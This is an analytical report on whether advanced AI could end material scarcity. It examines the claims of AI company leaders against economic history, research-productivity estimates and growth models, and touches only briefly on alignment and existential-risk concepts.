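# Whether Advanced AI Could End Material Scarcity, and the Risks of Getting the Transition Wrong

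## The argument that only AI can end scarcity, and what its terms mean

Material scarcity is the condition in which having more of one physical good or service means giving up some of another. Every recorded society, including rich ones, has lived with it. Several leaders of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies now predict that it will end, or come close to ending, because machines will do almost all human work at lower cost. People usually call the economy that would follow "post-scarcity".

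Some advocates go further and argue that only advanced AI could end scarcity. People who worry about AI add that a bad enough mistake during the transition, such as one that killed everyone or gave a small group permanent power, would rule out that outcome for good. Together, these claims imply that humanity has one way out of scarcity and one chance to take it. How much of this argument holds depends first on what "scarcity" means, and people use the word to mean different things.

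### Scarcity, and what its end could mean

Economists use "scarce" in a different sense from "in short supply". In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". In *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Howson (2020) describes this as still the most widely used definition of the subject. On Robbins's account, a thing is scarce when it could serve several purposes but not all of them at once, whether or not people are poor. An economy could multiply its output a hundredfold and still face scarcity in this sense, so long as people wanted more than it could provide and had to choose.

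That leaves two quite different conditions that someone might have in mind when predicting the end of scarcity.

In the weak sense of post-scarcity, everyone can reliably have the necessities and ordinary comforts of life for very little work or income. A household might, for example, pay for its food, heating, housing and medical care with what one adult earns in a single morning each week. It still couldn't afford both a bigger house and a boat, but choosing between them wouldn't put anything it needs at risk. Some rich households already live like this. The demanding part of the definition is that everyone must have these things reliably, which depends on who gets the goods as well as on how much the economy can produce.

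If scarcity ended in the strong sense, nobody would have to give up one wanted good to get another. The same household could have both the bigger house and the boat. It could also have the particular stretch of lakefront it wanted, even if forty other families wanted it too. Robbins's problem would be gone, at least for physical goods and services.

### From Marx to the AI companies

The idea predates computers. In notebooks from 1857 and 1858, later published as the *Grundrisse*, Karl Marx imagined machinery cutting necessary labour to a minimum and leaving people free for art and science. He thought ownership would have to change first, because capitalism had tendencies that worked against full automation.

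The forecast that later writers return to most often is by John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He reasoned from compound growth. If capital grew by 2 per cent a year, the world's equipment would increase about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year on top. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher by 2030, and that the economic problem "may be solved, or be at least within sight of solution", provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. People might then work fifteen hours a week, mostly to keep themselves content. (Working hours in fact stopped falling in the 1980s, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*.)

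Keynes used "solved" in a sense close to the weak one. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He thought absolute needs could be met to the point where people preferred to spend their energies on something else, but relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. His forecast therefore allows many wants to remain unsatisfied.

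In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), the American anarchist Murray Bookchin argued that the technology of the advanced economies had already made abundance possible, but that production for profit, the state and social hierarchy were preventing it. Neither his argument nor Keynes's depended on a new kind of machine. Keynes thought another century of saving and invention would be enough.

The present advocates put AI in the place where Keynes put compound interest, and their promises vary a great deal in size.

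Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promises the most. At a Paris conference in May 2024, he put the chance of a "benign scenario" at about 80 per cent (Fortune, 2024). In that scenario, probably nobody has a job, a "universal high income" replaces wages, and everyone can have "as much in the way of goods and services as they would like". Taken literally, this is the end of scarcity in the strong sense. In June 2026 he extended the prediction to money, which he thinks "will stop being relevant". Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*, explains Musk's reasoning. Robots would increase output faster than the money supply grew, prices would fall, and eventually nobody would need currency. The last step doesn't follow, because falling prices make each dollar worth more. Money loses its use only where people no longer have to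 choose between goods, so Musk's conclusion depends on assuming the end of scarcity in the strong sense from the start.

The company he runs makes a similar promise. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) predicts "the elimination of scarcity" and opens its list of principles with "Growth is infinite", adding that "growth in one area does not require decline in another". This is true of a growing economy over time, since a household can have more of everything next year than it has now, but the household must still choose between options this year. The plan also describes time as "our most limited resource", which makes time scarce in Robbins's sense, because it is limited and has many possible uses.

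Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that "with abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". He describes a loop in which people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots run mines, trucks and factories, and the factories produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. But his claim is theoretical and depends on good governance. He also expects people to find "new things to want", with their expectations rising as fast as capabilities. If they do, they will still have to choose between the things they want. Altman has since become more cautious about speed as well. In an August 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) summarises, he admitted that after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including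 himself, since he still works through his email and to-do lists much as he did before.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, promises the least. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he is confident about medicine but less confident about economic growth, where institutions, corruption and people's habits get in the way. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year. He puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. If income per person in sub-Saharan Africa grew by 20 per cent a year for ten years, it would reach about $12,000. No region has ever escaped poverty that fast, but people there would still have only about a sixth of the present American average. Amodei says that those who are behind "won't fully catch up", at least in the first few years.

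Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses the phrase "radical abundance" for what AI could bring, mainly through faster science. The phrase has no threshold, so it fits either sense. The company's own language is milder. When introducing a safety paper, Google (2025) called the technology "a catalyst for progress in many areas of life".

### Which machines the argument is about

The advocates also mean different kinds of AI. In this report, "advanced AI" means AI that can do nearly all the work people do, including physical work through robots, at lower cost. The more common term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Google defines as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. That definition leaves out physical work such as plumbing, nursing and harvesting. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across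 most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment.

This gap matters for scarcity because a system that designs a perfect house still hasn't built it. Amodei lists several limits that such a system would still face: experiments and construction take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and physical laws cannot be changed. He expects intelligence to get around many of these limits over time, but never all of them. Cost also matters, because a robot that picks fruit at ten times a picker's wage would not make fruit cheaper.

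### Three claims in one argument

With the terms in place, the argument comes apart into three claims.

1. The necessity claim: nothing short of advanced AI can end scarcity.
2. The sufficiency claim: advanced AI, if it goes well, could end scarcity.
3. The irreversibility claim: some mistakes in the transition would lose the chance permanently.

Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. If nothing can end scarcity, because land and energy will always force choices, then the necessity claim is trivially true, but AI is not sufficient and there is no chance to lose. If ordinary growth would end scarcity in two hundred years, AI would end it in thirty, and people could repair every accident along the way, then only the sufficiency claim is true. For the irreversibility claim, suppose that capable robots never become cheap, so AI could not have ended scarcity, but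 ordinary growth would have ended it slowly. If a government then uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove and freezes the economy, the chance to end scarcity is lost even though AI was neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The public statements support different claims. Musk comes close to asserting necessity. IBTimes UK's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Claims AI and Robotics Are 'Only Way' To Make Everyone Wealthy* quotes him as seeing "only basically one way to make everyone wealthy", namely AI and robotics. Gamepressure traces the remark to the U.S.–Saudi Investment Forum of 2025. "Wealthy" is weaker than "free of scarcity", so the remark supports the necessity claim only on a generous reading. Altman asserts sufficiency, with his two hedges. Amodei does not assert necessity. He writes that humanity was already heading towards the values he hopes will spread, such as fairness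 and personal autonomy, and that AI offers a chance "to get us there more quickly". He comes close to the irreversibility claim when he writes that many, though not all, of AI's benefits seem inevitable "unless the risks derail everything".

The argument can look stronger than it is if "ending scarcity" changes meaning partway through. The claim that AI is necessary is easier to defend in the strong sense, because nobody supposes that ordinary growth will give every family a lakefront home. The claim that AI is sufficient is easier to defend in the weak sense, which would mostly require cheap food, energy and medicine. Defending each claim in its easier sense does not show that AI is the only way to end scarcity in either sense, so both claims have to use the same one.

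### What could go permanently wrong

The irreversibility claim involves alignment, a term from AI risk research that means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The mistake researchers discuss most is building an advanced system that pursues something else and that people cannot switch off or correct. Altman's standard is stricter. He calls for a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which serves a person's short-term preferences so well that it overrides their long-term ones.

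An AI system that faithfully carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned under the first definition but badly misaligned under the second. It could also cause lock-in, in which a regime, a distribution of power or some other state of affairs becomes practically impossible to change. According to Huxiu, Altman now worries most that people will lose control of very capable AI, and that the effort to prevent this will concentrate too much power among a few people.

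The broadest term is existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in a 2002 paper for threats that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In a 2013 paper, he clarified that he meant potential for *desirable* development, and he counted permanent stagnation as a catastrophe alongside extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined existential risk more briefly as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

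Losing the chance of post-scarcity overlaps with existential catastrophe but is not the same thing. A world regime that kept everyone fed, housed and obedient forever could achieve weak post-scarcity and still count as an existential catastrophe. And if everyone already had weak post-scarcity, permanently failing to reach the strong kind would hardly be "drastic".

### Why a permanent loss differs from a delay

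Suppose, for illustration, that ending scarcity would bring the same benefit every year for the next thousand years. A ten-year delay would lose ten years of that benefit, while a permanent loss would forfeit all thousand. The delay therefore loses as much, on average, as a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss. On these numbers, anyone who could remove a 2 per cent chance of permanent loss by waiting ten years should wait.

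The result depends heavily on giving benefits in distant years the same weight as benefits now. If each year's benefit counts for 3 per cent less than the previous year's, as in an ordinary investment calculation, a ten-year delay loses about a quarter of the total benefit, and waiting is worthwhile only if it removes a risk of more than about 26 per cent. Much of the disagreement about how fast to go comes from how people weight future benefits.

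The other difference is that after a delay people can still notice what went wrong and try again, which is how most technologies became safe. Altman relies on this when he writes that some things will "go really wrong" but that society will "learn and adapt quickly", and Huxiu reports that he favours real-world deployment, incident reports and steady correction over working everything out in the laboratory. That method works only if people survive the mistake and still have the power to change course. Altman himself made human flourishing depend on "successfully navigating massive risks" in a 2023 post quoted in Basu's *why artificial general intelligence poses structural risks to society as we know it*.

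However, delay also causes permanent losses, because people die of diseases that AI would have cured if it had been developed sooner. A pause can also become a ban that nobody can lift, which is the kind of lock-in the pause was meant to prevent.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

The history of growth without advanced AI is partial evidence on whether AI is necessary. It shows how close people have come to ending scarcity in the weak sense and whether growth is slowing, though it cannot rule out a route that nobody has tried. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether AI would be sufficient. Growth models can be used to estimate output if machines could replace most labour, but the estimates depend on that assumption. Price theory helps identify the goods that would stay scarce however cheap the rest became, which matters most for the strong sense. Estimates of energy, materials and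 building speed set outer limits on production, and measurements of present AI systems show whether prices have begun to change. Income experiments are relevant to the word "everyone" in the weak sense, since an economy can produce plenty that many people still cannot afford.

Irreversibility is the hardest of the three claims to test, because nobody can observe permanent losses and count how often they happen. The evidence consists of arguments about how such a loss could happen, and of incidents and safety tests that show whether the early steps already occur. Decision models cannot settle any of the three claims, because they use an assumed probability for each one to calculate how much risk would be worth accepting, and how long it would be worth waiting, if those probabilities were right.

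## The historical record: what growth has achieved and whether it could finish without AI

For most of recorded history, living standards hardly changed. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes judged that between about 2000 BC and AD 1700, living standards in the civilised parts of the world were at most twice as high in the best periods as in others. Nearly all the progress against scarcity has come in the three centuries since. According to the necessity claim, continued growth of this kind would not be enough to end scarcity. Whether that is right depends on how much growth has already reduced scarcity and whether it can continue.

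### Light became almost free

Artificial light is the clearest success. Light of a given brightness is the same good in every century, unlike a house or a visit to the doctor. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated how efficiently people had turned fuel into light since Babylonian times. He then priced the light itself rather than the candles, kerosene or bulbs that produced it.

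His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives off in seventy minutes. *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, an article on Human Progress, a website that promotes optimism about technology and markets, lists his estimates of how long people had to work for that much light. People in the Palaeolithic needed 58 hours, mostly spent gathering wood. A worker in 1800 needed 5.4 hours, one in 1900 about 13 minutes, and one in 1992 less than half a second. The work required fell about 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992. An essay from AIER, an American free-market institute, quotes Nordhaus as saying that lighting efficiency rose by a factor of 900 over that period. The remaining factor of about fifty must have come mostly from energy getting cheaper relative to wages.

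Ordinary price statistics missed most of this. They tracked the price of candles and later of kerosene and electricity, but not the extra light people got for their money each time they switched. Nordhaus found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

A newer British series, measured in money, also shows a steep fall. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* puts the cost of a million lumen-hours at about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, both in prices of the year 2000. That is a 16,000-fold fall over seven centuries. Nordhaus found a larger fall over two centuries, mainly because he measured the cost in hours of work, and an hour of work now buys far more of everything.

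So ordinary invention can make a very expensive necessity almost free. But light is a favourable case, because engineers could keep finding better ways to make the same thing. No comparable series exists for housing or nursing.

### Extreme poverty fell for decades and then stalled

The usual measure of whether people can afford necessities as a whole is the World Bank's extreme poverty line, now $3 per person per day, adjusted for price differences between countries. Mahler (2026) estimates in *Extreme Poverty* that about 60 per cent of the world's population lived below that line in 1950 and about 10 per cent do today. The early figures are uncertain because few countries ran household surveys then, so Mahler had to infer poverty from national growth. Measurement has been better since 1990, and the World Bank's *Poverty* page reports that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from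 around 2.3 billion that year to 811 million in 2026. The Bank credits the decline largely to broad economic growth in East and South Asia.

That progress has stopped. The share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). If the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. Another 2.9 billion people live above the $3 line but on less than $8.30 a day, and the Bank describes most of the 3.7 billion people below $8.30 as one shock away from falling back into poverty. *The World Is Developing at Its Slowest Pace in 75 Years*, by Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues, bases the claim in its title on a broader set of indicators.

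Progress has stalled because the countries that grew fast have nearly eliminated extreme poverty, so their further growth can no longer bring the world total down. About half of the people still in extreme poverty live in eight countries, and Mahler finds that only India among them has made large gains in the last decade. If every country stays on its current path, the world's extreme poverty rate will rise to about 15 per cent by 2050, partly because population is growing five times faster in poor countries than elsewhere. That is an extrapolation, and a similar one made in 1975 would have missed China's rise.

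A separate United Nations index, which counts deprivations such as poor housing and lack of electricity, also worsened this year. The Korea Times' *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (2026) reports 1.2 billion people in acute poverty, up 51.5 million. This is weak evidence that poverty has started to worsen, because only 13 of the 108 countries had new data and population growth accounted for much of the increase.

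### Keynes was right about income and wrong about hours

Keynes's forecast of a four- to eightfold rise in living standards has held up very well for the United States. Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* puts real output per person in 2022 at 7.3 times its 1930 level. Growth of just 1 per cent a year would bring it to 7.9 times by 2030. Keynes had assumed no major wars or population increase, but his forecast came true even though the world fought the largest war in history and roughly quadrupled its population.

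Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week has not come true. The American full-time week shrank from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, and then the decline gradually stopped. If it had continued at the pace of 1930 to 1970, the week would still be about 27 hours in 2030, so Keynes's prediction required a faster decline.

One explanation, from Project Syndicate, is that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after 1980, leaving ordinary workers unable to afford more leisure. This can be only part of the answer, because Kuhn and Lozano (2008), in *The Expanding Workweek?*, found that long working weeks became more common between 1979 and 2006 among highly paid American men, who could most easily have cut back. People also took some of their extra leisure as longer retirements, which figures for weekly hours don't include.

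The other part is that people's idea of an ordinary standard of living rose with their income. If output per person is 7.3 times higher, producing the average American's 1930 standard of living takes about a seventh of today's work, or between five and six hours a week. This is only a rough average, since nobody can rent a 1930-standard flat or buy 1930-standard medical care at a seventh of the modern price. Still, by the standards of the people Keynes was writing for, the United States could already supply the comforts of weak post-scarcity with less work than he predicted, but Americans chose, or felt obliged, to keep working for more.

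### A bet on whether growth uses up the world

Growth could also limit itself by making raw materials scarcer. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet on whether this would happen with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

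World population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket had lost more than half its value.

The timing of the bet favoured Simon. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s, and the international cartel that propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, tested the same bet over ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won just over 60 per cent of them.

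This doesn't make Ehrlich right about scarcity. A decade is short compared with the time it takes to open a mine, so ten-year price changes mostly follow booms and slumps. The bet also adjusted for consumer prices, not wages. If the price of copper keeps up with inflation while real wages triple, an hour's work buys three times as much copper. By the measure Nordhaus used for light, metals could become more abundant even in decades when Simon would have lost. The wager is therefore poor evidence for either side, though both have drawn lessons from it.

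### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best evidence for the necessity claim comes from research on where growth comes from. In rich countries, lasting growth depends mostly on new ideas, meaning anything from a better seed to a better way of running a warehouse. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research it takes to keep growth going. They used a simple identity:

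growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise would not look like extra research. They then divided the growth rate by this number to get research productivity, the amount of growth each researcher produces.

They applied the method to cases where they could measure progress directly. The density of transistors on a computer chip has grown by about 35 per cent a year since the early 1970s, but keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and for years of life saved by medical research. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity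 has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate it halves every thirteen years, so the country has to double its research effort every thirteen years to keep growing at the same pace.

Nordhaus's work suggests that official statistics may miss most of the improvement in goods, in which case growth is faster and researchers are more productive than they appear. But this would explain away the decline in research productivity only if statisticians were missing far more now than in the 1930s. It also cannot affect the counts of transistors, bushels and deaths, which don't use a price index.

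If the trend continues, long-run growth depends on a short formula:

long-run growth rate = λ × n ÷ β

Here *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers. The constant λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work, and equals 1 if twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each 1 per cent improvement in technology lowers research productivity by β per cent. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3 for the American economy as a whole.

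With λ at 1 and β at 3, if the number of researchers grows 1 per cent a year, living standards grow a third of 1 per cent a year in the long run and take about two centuries to double. Sustaining 2 per cent growth in living standards would take 6 per cent more researchers every year. If the number of researchers stays constant, the long-run growth rate is zero.

Even if growth falls to zero in the long run, progress would continue in the meantime. Suppose living standards rise at the same rate as technology, currently 2 per cent a year. Once technology has doubled, each researcher is only an eighth as productive (two cubed is eight), so the same number of researchers would produce growth of 0.25 per cent. The table extends this calculation. For comparison, steady growth of 2 per cent would multiply living standards by about 7 in one century and 52 in two.

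| Change in number of researchers | Living standards after 100 years | After 200 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 1% a year | 2.2 times today's | 3.4 times | no ceiling, growth of 0.33% a year |
| Constant | 1.9 times | 2.4 times | no ceiling, but growth fades towards zero |
| Down 1% a year | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | never above about 1.9 times |

The formula fails in the last row, where it gives a negative growth rate for a 1 per cent annual decline. As the number of researchers falls, people keep the old ideas and find fewer and fewer new ones, so living standards level off. A negative rate would mean that people were forgetting old ideas.

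### What a shrinking population would do

Charles Jones, one of the study's four researchers, worked out the last case in general form in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). He showed that if population declines indefinitely, living standards settle at a fixed level while the population gradually disappears, a result he called the "Empty Planet." It holds even in older growth models in which ideas do not get harder to find, because eventually nobody is left to find them. When he let families in the model choose how many children to have, he found that a society with too few births for too long could reach a point where even the best policy would no longer restore growth.

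The world is slowly heading towards the first condition. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projected a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slight decline by 2100. Growth would average about 0.4 per cent a year until the peak. More than half of all countries already have fewer births than they need to keep their populations stable without immigration.

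However, the share of people who work as researchers can rise. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, roughly one person in 900. If that share rose tenfold, to a little over 1 per cent, the number of researchers could grow by 2 per cent a year for more than a century without any population growth. China's universities have already driven much of the recent increase, and millions of talented people in poor countries never get the schooling that research requires. The share cannot rise forever, but this source of growth could last a century or two.

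These results only partly support the claim that AI is necessary to end scarcity. They imply that growth can continue at today's pace only if something eventually replaces the growing supply of human researchers. AI that does research is the obvious candidate, and some growth models substitute it for human researchers. But scarcity might still end without AI even if growth slows, because much of the world could become far richer without any new ideas.

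### Routes that need no advanced AI

A poor country can grow by adopting ideas that rich countries already have, even if new ideas are getting harder to find. In South Korea and China, income per person grew by more than 6 per cent a year for about three decades. At 6 per cent, income rises tenfold in forty years.

The obstacles are mostly political. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to bring extreme poverty down to 10 per cent by 2050, and all but 10 of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or high levels of corruption. The World Bank says growth is necessary but not enough on its own, and also calls for investment in infrastructure, education and institutions. It estimates that raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable non-poor workers could cut poverty by nearly half.

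The World Bank also argues in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Even if that is right, AI would only speed up progress that could happen without it. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says that these countries should adapt small, cheap tools and "do not need large models or big data centers," so the Bank does not mean advanced AI. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and they would need it before they could use AI.

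Cheap solar power may help with that. Roser (2020), in *Why Did Renewables Become So Cheap So Fast?*, reports that the inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019. The price fell by about a fifth with each doubling of installed capacity, thanks to larger factories and many small improvements in manufacturing. The price of light fell in a similar way, but energy matters more because almost every other good takes energy to produce. Modules are only part of the cost of reliable power, which also requires storage, wires and installers.

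Redistribution could end the worst poverty without any growth. Giving $3 a day to each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $890 billion a year, roughly half of 1 per cent of world output. The amount needed is smaller, because most of them already have something.

But redistribution alone would not make everyone comfortable. The World Bank uses $28 a day as its standard of prosperity. World output is very roughly $58 per person per day, of which a little over half goes on household consumption. If everyone consumed exactly the same amount, each person would have a little more than $28 a day. Redistribution could therefore bring everyone up to the standard only if it were perfectly equal and did not reduce output.

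### How little a decent life might require

Another approach is to count the physical goods that a decent life requires, and then the resources needed to supply them. The list in *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) includes 15 square metres of heated or cooled floor space per person, 50 litres of clean water a day, enough food, a fridge, schooling and health care. Every household would have a laptop, and everyone over ten would have a phone. Each person could travel between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres a year, depending on where they live.

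The researchers then calculated the energy needed to provide all this to everyone in 2050 with the most efficient technology available today. The total was about 150 exajoules a year, more than 60 per cent below current use and close to the level of the 1960s, when the population was a third as large. Hickel and Sullivan (2024), in *How Much Growth Is Required to Achieve Good Lives for All?*, extended the approach to materials and concluded that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 per cent of the energy and resources the world uses now.

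If these estimates are roughly right, it is physically possible to provide everyone with the necessities of weak post-scarcity while staying well below any upper limit on energy use. But the estimates depend on strong assumptions. In the energy study, everyone lives in an efficient new or rebuilt home, and nobody consumes much more than the minimum. The estimates also cover energy and materials but not hours of work, so they don't show whether people could have these necessities for "very little work", as the weak sense requires.

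### The post-growth case and the replies to it

Post-growth scholars draw the political conclusion from this research that rich countries should stop pursuing growth. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply that view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They support the view by arguing that economic activity is tightly tied to energy and material use, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and that growth in rich countries is fading anyway.

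Economists who defend growth have long-standing answers to these points. On the first, Paul Romer, who won a Nobel prize for his work on ideas and growth, has argued that growth comes from better recipes rather than more cooking. Efficient lamps illustrate both this argument and its limits. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, found that lighting in Britain became about 1,000 times more efficient between 1800 and 2000, but the amount of light each person used rose about 6,500-fold, so the energy used for each person's lighting rose about sixfold. Economists use the term demand rebound for the rise in use when a good becomes cheaper.

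The record on carbon emissions is also mixed. *Is Green Growth Happening?* (Vogel and Hickel, 2023) found eleven rich countries whose emissions fell while their economies grew. But at the rates those countries achieved, cutting their emissions by 95 per cent would take more than two centuries on average.

The claim about wellbeing is weaker. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found no income above which people stop reporting more satisfaction with their lives. Each doubling of income went with about the same gain for rich and poor. An extra $1,000 therefore does far more for a poor person, which favours redistribution but doesn't show that growth stops mattering. On the third point, both sides accept the growth economists' finding that research productivity is falling, but they disagree about whether to welcome the slowdown.

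The main dispute is over how much is enough. Roser (2021), in *How Much Economic Growth Is Necessary to Reduce Global Poverty Substantially?*, calculated that the world economy would have to grow at least fivefold to bring poverty everywhere down to Denmark's level, using a poverty line of $30 a day. Hickel and Sullivan's standard could be met with less than a third of present resource use. The two results are compatible because Roser's standard is life in Denmark, while Hickel and Sullivan's includes 15 square metres of living space and a shared laptop, and "ordinary comforts" could mean either.

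O'Neill and colleagues also argue that developing advanced AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would train it to pursue growth, possibly at humanity's expense. They would rather have AI "satisfice", that is, meet several separate needs at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. Caps on energy and material use would prevent efficiency gains from turning into higher consumption. Without such limits, they warn, the "radical abundance" that Hassabis and others promise could end in ecological collapse.

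The caps would work as intended if governments enforced them, because a fixed limit on energy use leaves no room for rebound. The training argument has a gap, because a company's wish to grow does not by itself make economic growth a goal of the system it sells, which may be trained to answer questions or write software. Commercial pressure can make developers careless, but that is a different mechanism. The paper also claims that abundance for all is more likely under post-growth than under capitalism, but it offers no model or historical case to support the comparison. *Reviewing Studies of Degrowth* (Savin and van den Bergh, 2024) found the same weakness in earlier work, with almost 90 per cent of 561 studies offering opinions rather than analysis.

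### What is left of the necessity claim

Ending scarcity of necessities, in the weak sense of post-scarcity, does not require advanced AI. Growth has already supplied necessities to billions of people, and existing technology could supply everyone else with better government or more sharing. The stall since 2019 gives little reason for confidence that governments will do this, but advanced AI would not by itself end civil wars or corruption.

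The claim that advanced AI is needed is more plausible for the "very little work" part of the definition. Suppose a typical household in a rich country spends 60 per cent of its earnings on necessities and ordinary comforts. To buy the same things with one morning's pay a week, about a tenth of its earnings, it would need six times its present income. At 2 per cent growth, that takes about ninety years. With a constant number of researchers and β at 3, it takes about 3,600 years, and if the number of researchers shrinks by 1 per cent a year, income never reaches that level. So if the goal is for everyone to have today's rich-country comforts for a morning's work a week within a few centuries, there is a reasonable case that something like advanced AI is needed. On that view, never building it would also be a serious permanent loss.

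The case depends on β staying near 3 and on people keeping their standards fixed, which Americans did not do after 1930. If standards keep rising with income, neither ordinary growth nor AI will bring people any closer to working only in the morning.

Ordinary growth clearly cannot end scarcity in the strong sense. If forty families want the same stretch of lakefront, making each of them a hundred times richer would only drive up its price. For advanced AI to be the only remaining route, it would have to do something about the lakefront that growth cannot.

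## Growth models: how much more an economy could produce with advanced AI

Economists use growth models to estimate how much advanced AI could add to output. These models are equations that link an economy's machines, workers and ideas to the amount it produces. The estimates range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to infinite output within six years. Most of that gap comes from a few assumptions about what AI can do, and simple arithmetic can show how each one works.

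### Machines that can build more machines

In an ordinary economy, extra machines bring smaller and smaller gains because people have to run them. A bakery with four bakers and four ovens gains little from a fifth oven.

Suppose an economy has $100 of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and produces $50 of output a year. People save 40 per cent of output, or $20, and spend it on new capital, while 5 per cent of the old capital, or $5, wears out. Capital grows to $115 in the first year. The number of workers never changes, so 1 per cent more capital adds only about 0.4 per cent to output. Growth slows every year and stops once output is about 2.5 times its starting level, because by then all saving goes into replacing worn-out capital.

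Now suppose machines can do everything the workers did. The fifth oven comes with a fifth baker, so doubling the capital doubles the output, however much capital there already is:

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

growth rate = 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 15 per cent a year

In this model, output doubles about every five years even without new ideas, because people can produce labour by saving. Labour was previously the only input they could not produce that way.

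The 15 per cent growth rate depends heavily on the numbers assumed, though. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses figures that put American capital at about three and a half years of output, so a dollar of capital produces about 29 cents a year, rather than the 50 in the example above. With 29 cents and a saving rate of 25 per cent, the same formula gives growth of about 2 per cent, which is no faster than today. Replacing workers therefore speeds up growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce. If they are, people will have good reason to save more. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek sets the return on capital in such an economy at output per unit of capital minus depreciation, which would be 45 per cent a year in the example above.

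### Machines that also do research

New ideas are getting harder for human researchers to find, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. If machines do the research, the number of researchers can grow as fast as the number of machines. Suppose a fixed share of the machines works on research, and 1 per cent more research raises technology by a third of 1 per cent, in line with the American estimates. Better technology then makes every machine more productive, so the economy builds machines faster, and some of the new machines do research.

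If technology kept pace with research without delay, growth in the example would rise from 15 per cent a year to about 22 per cent after five years and 39 per cent after ten. After about seventeen years, the equations give infinite output, which economists call a singularity. No real economy could reach one, so the model must leave out whatever would slow growth first, such as the time it takes to build a power station.

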